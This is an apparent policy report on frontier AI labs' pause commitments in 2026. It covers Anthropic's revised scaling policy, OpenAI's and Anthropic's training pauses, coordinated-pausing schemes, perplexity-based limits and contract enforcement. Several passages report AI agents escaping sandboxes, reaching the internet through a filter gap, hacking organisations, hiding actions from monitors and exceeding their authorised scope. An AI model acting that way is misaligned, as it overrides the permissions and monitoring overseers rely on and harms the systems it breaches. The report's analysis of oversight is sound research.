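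In June 2026 Anthropic made a conditional promise at the end of an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors did the same and others could verify that they had (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

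A binding conditional promise can work even under the table's original payoffs, but Anthropic's version is weaker. Its wording, "we expect", is a forecast, which a company can change without breaking its word. The offer also depended on a way for companies to verify each other's compliance, and Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. So an American rival that stopped now could not be sure that Anthropic would follow.

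The newest promises depend on what a company's leaders believe. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. On the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Neither company named any evidence that would oblige it to conclude that it had reached that point.

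### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic removed a smaller promise from its policy before it changed its pledge to pause. Its 2023 policy graded models and their safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL) and committed the company "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4.

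A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that a revision of October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a threshold was near, and that these were still missing. The main version history didn't list the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. The company had a defensible answer, but an outsider would have needed to compare versions line by line to learn that the promise was gone.

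The larger change came with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy largely replaces the pledge with a duty to set out planned safety work in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and to assess the dangers of the company's models in Risk Reports.

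The reason was competition, and Anthropic explained its reasoning in its June essay. In a passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. This is the exposure problem again, and the race models support it.

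Critics can accept that argument and still object to the revision. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. After the earlier episode, Obsolete had asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny, and that question matters even more for a pledge to stop. People outside the company may have relied on the pledge when they decided how much regulation to demand, or where to work. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the case for dropping the pledge was available then too. Mowshowitz disputes another part of the reasoning, arguing that losing the lead would not end Anthropic's influence, since Amodei concedes that a company can pull others towards better practice without being the leader.

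In the company's defence, a promise that nobody would keep under pressure is worth little to rivals, and admitting this is more honest than waiting to break the promise. Rivals could learn more from a narrower promise if the company meant to keep it.

The new condition is very narrow, though. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the remaining commitment will seldom apply. It mainly covers cases where a company risks least by pausing, because no rival is close enough to exploit the pause.

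### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, companies' actions only loosely matched their written promises. Before its first pause, OpenAI announced in July that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed a slowdown to that incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, also gave security and alignment concerns as the reasons for the halt.

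The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Neither measure required changes to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers.

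The August pause is the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, because OpenAI paused partly because of a threshold it had written in advance. But the company restarted the large training run four days before it announced that Astra had crossed that threshold. Under its framework, a Critical rating called for stronger safeguards but did not require training to stay paused.

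The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to answer a search question from an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to query other search engines with code. It then found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed both that the model could not get online and that monitors would catch it if it did.

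OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause restricted the company's own use of these models as well as their development. Less capable models were exempt. Customers probably kept their access, because OpenAI's later announcement referred to restarting "internal inference".

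The company also said it would resume only after it had validated that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). These conditions were tasks to complete, and OpenAI set no public standard for how well the systems had to perform. During the red-teaming, teams of agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws it had found, concluded that agents had no trivial way to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors, and resumed on 1 October.

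That was 11 days after the incident. The company-wide part of the pause was probably shorter, since OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the rest later. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the incident. The day before, two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported vulnerabilities they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

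OpenAI has not published a figure for what it calls the competitive cost of this pause. It did abandon the model involved in the incident, even though the model's reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, and so lost whatever it had spent on that run.

While the training pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, and KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. This is the clearest case in which employees' objections seem to have mattered. OpenAI set no end date for the decision, and it lost fewer sales than it otherwise would have because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. The decision applied only to the release, so it left OpenAI free to train its next model, and the company was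 training again within days.

### Anthropic's halts and its six-week delay

Anthropic's summer pauses had a similar origin. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes both steps. Anthropic's other training could continue, so the burden was probably modest.

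On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining until January. Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. He said that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company is doing with the time. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.

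Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all, according to UA.News. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. But it still had new products to sell, having announced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks before the essay.

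Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies follow one another closely and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of it. Six weeks looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own speed. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate held for a year and Anthropic stopped for six weeks of it, the remaining 46 weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

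Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The stock had been trading for only 11 days, and a one-day movement can have many causes, so the delay may still have cost the company money. But the rise is evidence against the common assumption that shareholders will force a listed company to race.

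Skeptics have a less flattering explanation for a pause that requires little sacrifice, which is that a visible sacrifice helps the company lobby. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. But Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies and to exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such rules would fall first on Anthropic and its largest rivals, which counts against the skeptics' explanation. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed its record, finds that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

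Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, which leaves the company free to change them. He has promised to extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but Anthropic itself will decide whether that condition is met.

### What a rival can rely on

Two firms slowed down alone several times in 2026, which only partly contradicts the prediction of race models that a firm will not do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the danger depends on the most advanced system in the industry, so a firm that slows down alone gets no safety in return. But an agent that breaks out of OpenAI's network creates risks mostly for OpenAI, such as lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and the company can reduce those risks by stopping its own training for a week or two. Most of the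 2026 pauses addressed risks of this kind. They followed incidents or bad test results and ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs, so they are weak evidence that a developer would stop for a danger that all developers create together.

Anthropic's November delay fits less well, because nothing had gone wrong. But better protection against theft mainly benefits Anthropic, and six weeks is short enough for a company to accept on its own.

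A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long the other side will stay paused. In each of these cases the developer chose what triggered the pause, what it covered and when it ended, and could have changed any of these without breaking a promise. A rival could also stay paused too long because news can arrive late. If it had matched OpenAI's September pause and waited for OpenAI's announcement, it would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. Incidents can stay hidden for longer. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

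Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay will be more informative than the original delay. If its safety work is behind schedule and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will give up far more by extending the delay than it did by announcing it.

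## Shared pauses between companies: triggers, limits and release conditions

In a shared pause, several developers agree in advance to pause together, and they settle what will trigger the pause, what work will stop and when it may restart. Each developer gives up some control, because a rival's test result can halt its own training.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes a scheme for shared pauses between companies. The trigger is a dangerous-capability test like those in safety frameworks. A model "fails" the test if it turns out to have the capability.

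### How one failed test stops everyone

The scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
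5. Work resumes once the model reaches an agreed safety threshold.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly copy the result. A company cannot recall a model after letting people download it, so members would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

If the leading developers had belonged to such a scheme in September, with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as their trigger, OpenAI would have had to withhold GPT-6 Astra, and its rivals would have had to stop work on similar models. The companies would probably have argued first about what counts as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute, but do not settle on a definition, and every rival would have a reason to want a narrow one.

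The failing developer can notify the others directly, publish the result, or tell a third party that passes it on. An auditor with several clients could be that third party, under a standard clause in its contracts. Speed matters because the other companies keep training until they hear.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the release condition a stricter safety threshold than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could adjust its model until it just passed the test it had failed. They expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed, and accept that whoever decides when to end the pause will need some discretion.

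A shared pause also needs a rule for leaving. If a member can withdraw without notice, it can restart training while the others are still stopped. A notice period longer than the others need to restart would remove most of that head start, as long as the departing member didn't restart before the period ended.

### From public pressure to a common auditor

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

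| | Who runs the tests | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
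| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, and it was already close to normal practice in 2023, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Companies can design their own tests so that their models stay below the threshold, and public attention may fade before a profitable model comes along. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts had nothing to lose by agreeing, so their answers are poor evidence of what a company would do with a finished product.

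A pausing agreement adds a contract, penalties and an independent arbitrator. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign one. Even if they did, a company could break the contract and pay the fine, because courts in many countries rarely force a party to do what it promised. Developers could instead make separate agreements with an industry body that makes pausing a condition of membership. One such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Alaga and Schuett think this route might also avoid antitrust problems, but they are not antitrust lawyers and do not claim to have settled the question.

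They find the mutual auditor most promising. One organisation would run the same tests on every member's models, apply the same thresholds, and use its access to check whether members had stopped. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do this. METR has since examined systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company has announced that METR has the power to order a pause.

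Giving one body that power has drawbacks. A wrong decision could cost a developer billions of dollars. Some tests are dangerous because the auditor has to draw out the harmful behaviour. If several auditors share the work, a company that has fallen behind may look for one willing to fail the leader's model, since the resulting pause would give it time to catch up. A leader could also report a false alarm to freeze its rivals. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, reasoning that a faked result would require too many people to keep quiet.

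A pause can also delay progress without preventing it. Developers that may not train large models could improve their methods on small ones, then advance suddenly when the pause ends. Because safety research sometimes makes models more capable, Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power and data available for it during a pause, though this would also slow the research that the pause is meant to allow time for.

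Their answer to the worry about China looks less convincing now. They expected American pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up. They also thought export controls on chips would hold those companies back, and that fear of the Communist Party gave the companies less reason to build frontier models. But Alibaba now has plans for superintelligence, and a year-long pause could use up the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

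### Choosing what to measure

A good trigger would give warning before a model becomes dangerous, mean the same thing at every company and be hard to manipulate, but none of the candidates meets all three criteria.

A limit on training compute is the easiest to apply in advance, because a developer knows roughly how much processing power it will use before it starts. But companies keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run just under the original limit would match one that had needed eight times as much. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. The parties would have to keep renegotiating any compute limit downward.

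Dangerous-capability tests are closer than compute caps to measuring what people fear. But a company must build most or all of a model before anyone can test it, and testers find only the abilities they look for. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Amodei nevertheless prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. In September he suggested checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A model that reached a certain capability could not advance or go on sale until its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. Each checkpoint would therefore set both the trigger for a pause and the condition for ending it. By November he wanted a qualified agency to set the thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he proposed no values.

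Companies could also base a pause on how far AI has taken over AI research, since many of them expect this to speed up everything else. Amodei proposes a law that would bar developers from using a much more capable model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days after training, except for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's own 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

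A trigger based on the share of research that AI performs would be harder to define. Someone would have to decide whether an AI's experiment counts as human work if an engineer approves it. The share could also mislead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI could bring a sudden change by contributing to just one part of development, the search for better pretraining methods. People might still be doing most of the other work when that happened.

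### What perplexity measures

Pachocki proposes a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity is a score for how well it does this on text it has not seen. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard definition. For a text of t tokens, with pᵢ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

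log-perplexity = −(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 80% in one place and 20% in another. Its log-perplexity is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92, and its perplexity is 2.5. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options.

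OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the log-perplexities that Pachocki published and the probabilities calculated from them. The probabilities are geometric averages and assume that the logarithms are natural.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
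|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities that he cannot predict |

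Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it has stayed useful while ordinary benchmarks have become too easy. It also tracks progress in pretraining whether people or AI systems made the discoveries. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

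*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, adds that nobody has specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. To stop before the abilities Pachocki expects next, developers would have to set the limit between 0.76 and 0.70. That gap is smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI has already reached 0.76.

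Past figures give little guidance on where to set a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also expects the scores to flatten as they approach the unknown amount of randomness in the text itself, so that ever smaller improvements bring larger gains in ability. Successive limits would then need to be progressively closer together, and the measurements more precise.

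### Why reasoning escapes the measure

OpenAI takes these scores from a model that has finished pretraining and only predicts text. Much of what makes current systems useful comes from later training. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason in a chain of thought before it answers, check its steps and use tools. A model trained this way can solve problems it couldn't solve before, although it starts from the same pretrained model with the same perplexity. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of the measure.

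Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores on OpenAI's graph, although they are nearly three years apart. He thinks almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Perplexity also does not measure the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August or the agent's behaviour that led to its September pause. Pachocki proposes other measurements alongside perplexity, but these would have to cover post-training for the limit to address such problems.

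Comparing companies is difficult too. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models from five families and found that this alone could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 21% from GPT-3.5 to the model that did so well in mathematics (calculated from the published logarithms). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts, but a difference in tokens could hide a difference in ability.

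Microsoft has made one fair comparison, using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test code. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI head, proposes that other companies measure prediction error per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need a test text that nobody had trained on and that didn't favour any company's data.

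*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis in which the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity, a prediction score where lower is better. If a model becomes more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate, its score gets worse. This matters more once a limit is based on the score, because developers, who until now have wanted low scores, would gain from scores that make a model look worse than it is. A company could get such a score by leaving out training data that resembles the test.

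On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, built a broader proposal on Pachocki's. They want evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would make monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow what a model is doing, the main condition for passing the first threshold. But perplexity can be used only to compare models with each other, not to measure how far a model exceeds a person, so the proposed limit still has no scale.

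Other companies have reasons not to publish their scores. Anthropic went public in November. Mowshowitz notes that it must stay largely silent until 14 December and that investors could sue over figures missing from its prospectus. He still wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

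Even with a perfect trigger, the first company to commit to a pause may be the only one that does. An assurance contract removes this risk because it binds its signatories only once enough parties have joined.

Suppose there are five developers, and each one that holds back loses 2 units but gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. A developer that holds back alone ends up with 1 − 2 = −1, so nobody wants to go first. If all five hold back, each gains 5 − 2 = 3.

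Suppose the developers can now sign a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed. Signing is safe because if anyone refuses, the pledge never starts and everyone stays at 0. When four have signed, the last developer gets 3 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it joins.

With a lower threshold of four signatures, the four signatories get 4 − 2 = 2 each, while the fifth developer gets 4 without giving up anything. It would get only 3 by joining, so it stays out, and each developer would rather be the one outside. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, but then a single company that doesn't believe in the danger can block the pledge. The example also makes partial agreements look better than they do in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where one outsider could cancel most of the benefit of the other four stopping.

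The pledge deals with exposure before it starts, but once all five developers are bound, each still has some temptation to carry on secretly, because its payoff would be 4 instead of 3. The others still need to detect a breach quickly or impose an expected penalty greater than 1.

Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if its leading competitors did is similarly conditional but not binding. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies conditional commitments to employees instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

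The process would start with a survey to find values of N and K that researchers might accept. A website would then verify signatories' employers, keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish a running count for each laboratory without identifying it. The sample counts in the proposal are 27, 98 and 125. If each laboratory needed 50 signatures (N = 50), the pledge would not start, even though 250 people had signed, because one laboratory had only 27. This requirement protects signatories from handing the lead to a rival, but it also lets the most reluctant workforce block the pledge.

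The proposed walkout has serious practical problems. Any method of verifying a work email address risks alerting the employer. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on American work visas might have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers could face worse than dismissal. Signatories who failed to walk out would face no penalty. A walkout also does less damage to a laboratory as AI takes over more of its research, and the proposal's author conceded in a reply to a commenter that researchers' chance to have a major effect may be closing.

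### What companies have called for and signed

As of early December 2026, no company had disclosed that a shared pause between frontier developers was in force. Calls for one go back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organised the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not, but the leading developers did not pause.

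That letter proposed a pause of fixed length, with no test for starting or ending it. Alaga and Schuett, writing six months later, tied their scheme to test results partly for this reason. They also feared that early warnings might make people less willing to listen to later ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

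Company employees signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but they could not commit their employers. By September the chief executives had taken up the subject. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei followed with an essay that proposes, as its second step, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would host the talks and grant narrow antitrust exemptions where necessary.

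Amodei's September essay called for pacing, not a pause, and in November he again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay did not commit Anthropic to a slower schedule. Mowshowitz reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic's six-week delay came later and was its own decision. According to The Information's October article *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took OpenAI employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, but agreement among all the frontier developers still looked difficult.

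The companies did sign one document together. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms at length. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems;
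- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator make the same check;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The Accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new law, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into legislation later. It also lacks most of the parts of a shared pause. None of its four undertakings includes a capability limit or a duty to stop, and each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method, so a result that worried one company's auditor might not worry another's.

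The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could negotiate a trigger at those meetings. Altman has suggested perplexity as a topic for the meetings, according to Mint. Microsoft, the only other company known to have published a score on OpenAI's test, is not a signatory, and neither is any Chinese developer.

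## Contracts, deposits and penalties

A company that breaks the White House Accord pays no penalty. Developers could instead sign a contract that sets a penalty for breaking it, and have a court or a computer program collect the money.

### Punishing only the companies that sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether penalties should fall on every developer that cuts corners or only on those that promised not to. Its model uses a longer version of the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, with the same payoffs per round and the same speeds (1 for safe work, 1.5 for unsafe). Two developers race to complete 100 steps, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, split if they tie, and an unsafe winner again risks a setback that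 wipes out its earnings.

The table gives a developer's average payoff per round, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 |

At a 20% risk, the developers earn more if both are unsafe. At 60%, they would earn more if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe when the other is safe. At 90%, neither gains by doing this. With these numbers, the developers' individual and joint interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

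Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both sign. A signatory that works unsafely may be slowed down as punishment, while a developer that refused to sign can work unsafely without being punished. Developers who are willing to sign and keep the promise also work unsafely if the other side won't sign. In a simulated population of 100 developers, who tend to copy whatever earns the most, nearly everyone refuses to sign and works unsafely when the danger is low. In the lower part of the conflict range, developers who sign, keep the promise and punish those who break it take over. At higher risks, developers work safely without an agreement.

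This arrangement works better than punishing everyone in two situations. When the danger is low and punishment hurts its target badly and the punisher little, universal punishment suppresses risk-taking that would have been beneficial. When the danger is moderate and punishment sets back whoever imposes it, universal punishment leaves a lot of unsafe work in place, and the voluntary promise removes much of it. The promise works because refusing to sign no longer lets a developer exploit a careful rival. In the table, at a 60% risk, a developer that refuses faces an unsafe rival and gets 31, while two that sign and keep their word get 51 each.

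The low-risk result depends on the model's assumption that a setback destroys only the developer's own winnings. "Over-regulation" therefore means stopping developers from taking gambles that are worth taking for them. If the public shared the loss, punishing everyone might be right even at a 20% risk.

The paper also compares punishment by the other signatory with punishment by an institution. A punished cheat loses 1 unit of speed. If the other signatory loses only 0.3 by punishing, cheats do badly. If it loses 1, a safe developer has to stop completely to punish, and some cheats survive. Signatories can also keep their own promise and leave the punishing to others. An institution avoids both problems and gives similar results overall, although a milder penalty of 0.5 works less well in the conflict range because it only slows a cheat to the speed of a safe developer. But the model's institution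 costs nothing to run and detects every breach. A real one has a budget, and simulations in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) suggest that it should spend a good part of it on persuading people to join, not only on policing members.

The model covers only two developers at a time and treats their conduct as either safe or unsafe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges the second limit for this whole line of work. Han and colleagues also assume that ordinary legal contracts can enforce agreements, which is more difficult than it may seem.

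### What an American court would enforce

The usual remedy for a broken contract in the United States is compensation for the other party's loss. A developer that sued a rival for secretly training a model during an agreed pause would have to show how much profit it lost because of the breach rather than for other reasons. If the pause was meant to prevent an accident that never happened, there may be no loss to measure. The public, which would suffer most from a disaster, is not a party to the contract.

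Compensation can still deter some breaches. In the two-developer table, a developer that cheats gains 2 and its rival loses 3, so full compensation removes the incentive to cheat if the chance of having to pay it is at least two thirds.

Courts rarely order a party to do what it promised, because they normally do so only when money would be an inadequate remedy. A developer enforcing an agreement not to train a model would have a decent argument that money is inadequate, since no payment undoes the release of a dangerous model. An order not to train is also easier to supervise than an order to carry out complicated work. But a judge would have to learn of the breach before the training run ended. And if the agreement broke competition law, the court would generally refuse to enforce it, so any party could abandon it.

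The parties can try to avoid having to prove their losses by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts came to accept such sums, known as liquidated damages, where losses were hard to establish, but they do not enforce penalties (International Franchise Association, 2026). The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, requires the sum to be "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss".

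An opinion published by Illinois Courts shows how strictly judges can apply the rule against penalties. The buyers of four shopping malls agreed that a title company would hold back $4.3 million of the price until a supermarket had leased a larger space and obtained its permits. The permits came 91 days late. The trial judge gave the buyers the whole sum, but the state's appeals court reversed because the $4.3 million represented the value of the entire lease, which the buyers still had. The buyers had put their lost rent at about $47,000 a month. The court added that a clause meant merely "to secure performance" is a penalty, so the injured party can recover only the losses it proves.

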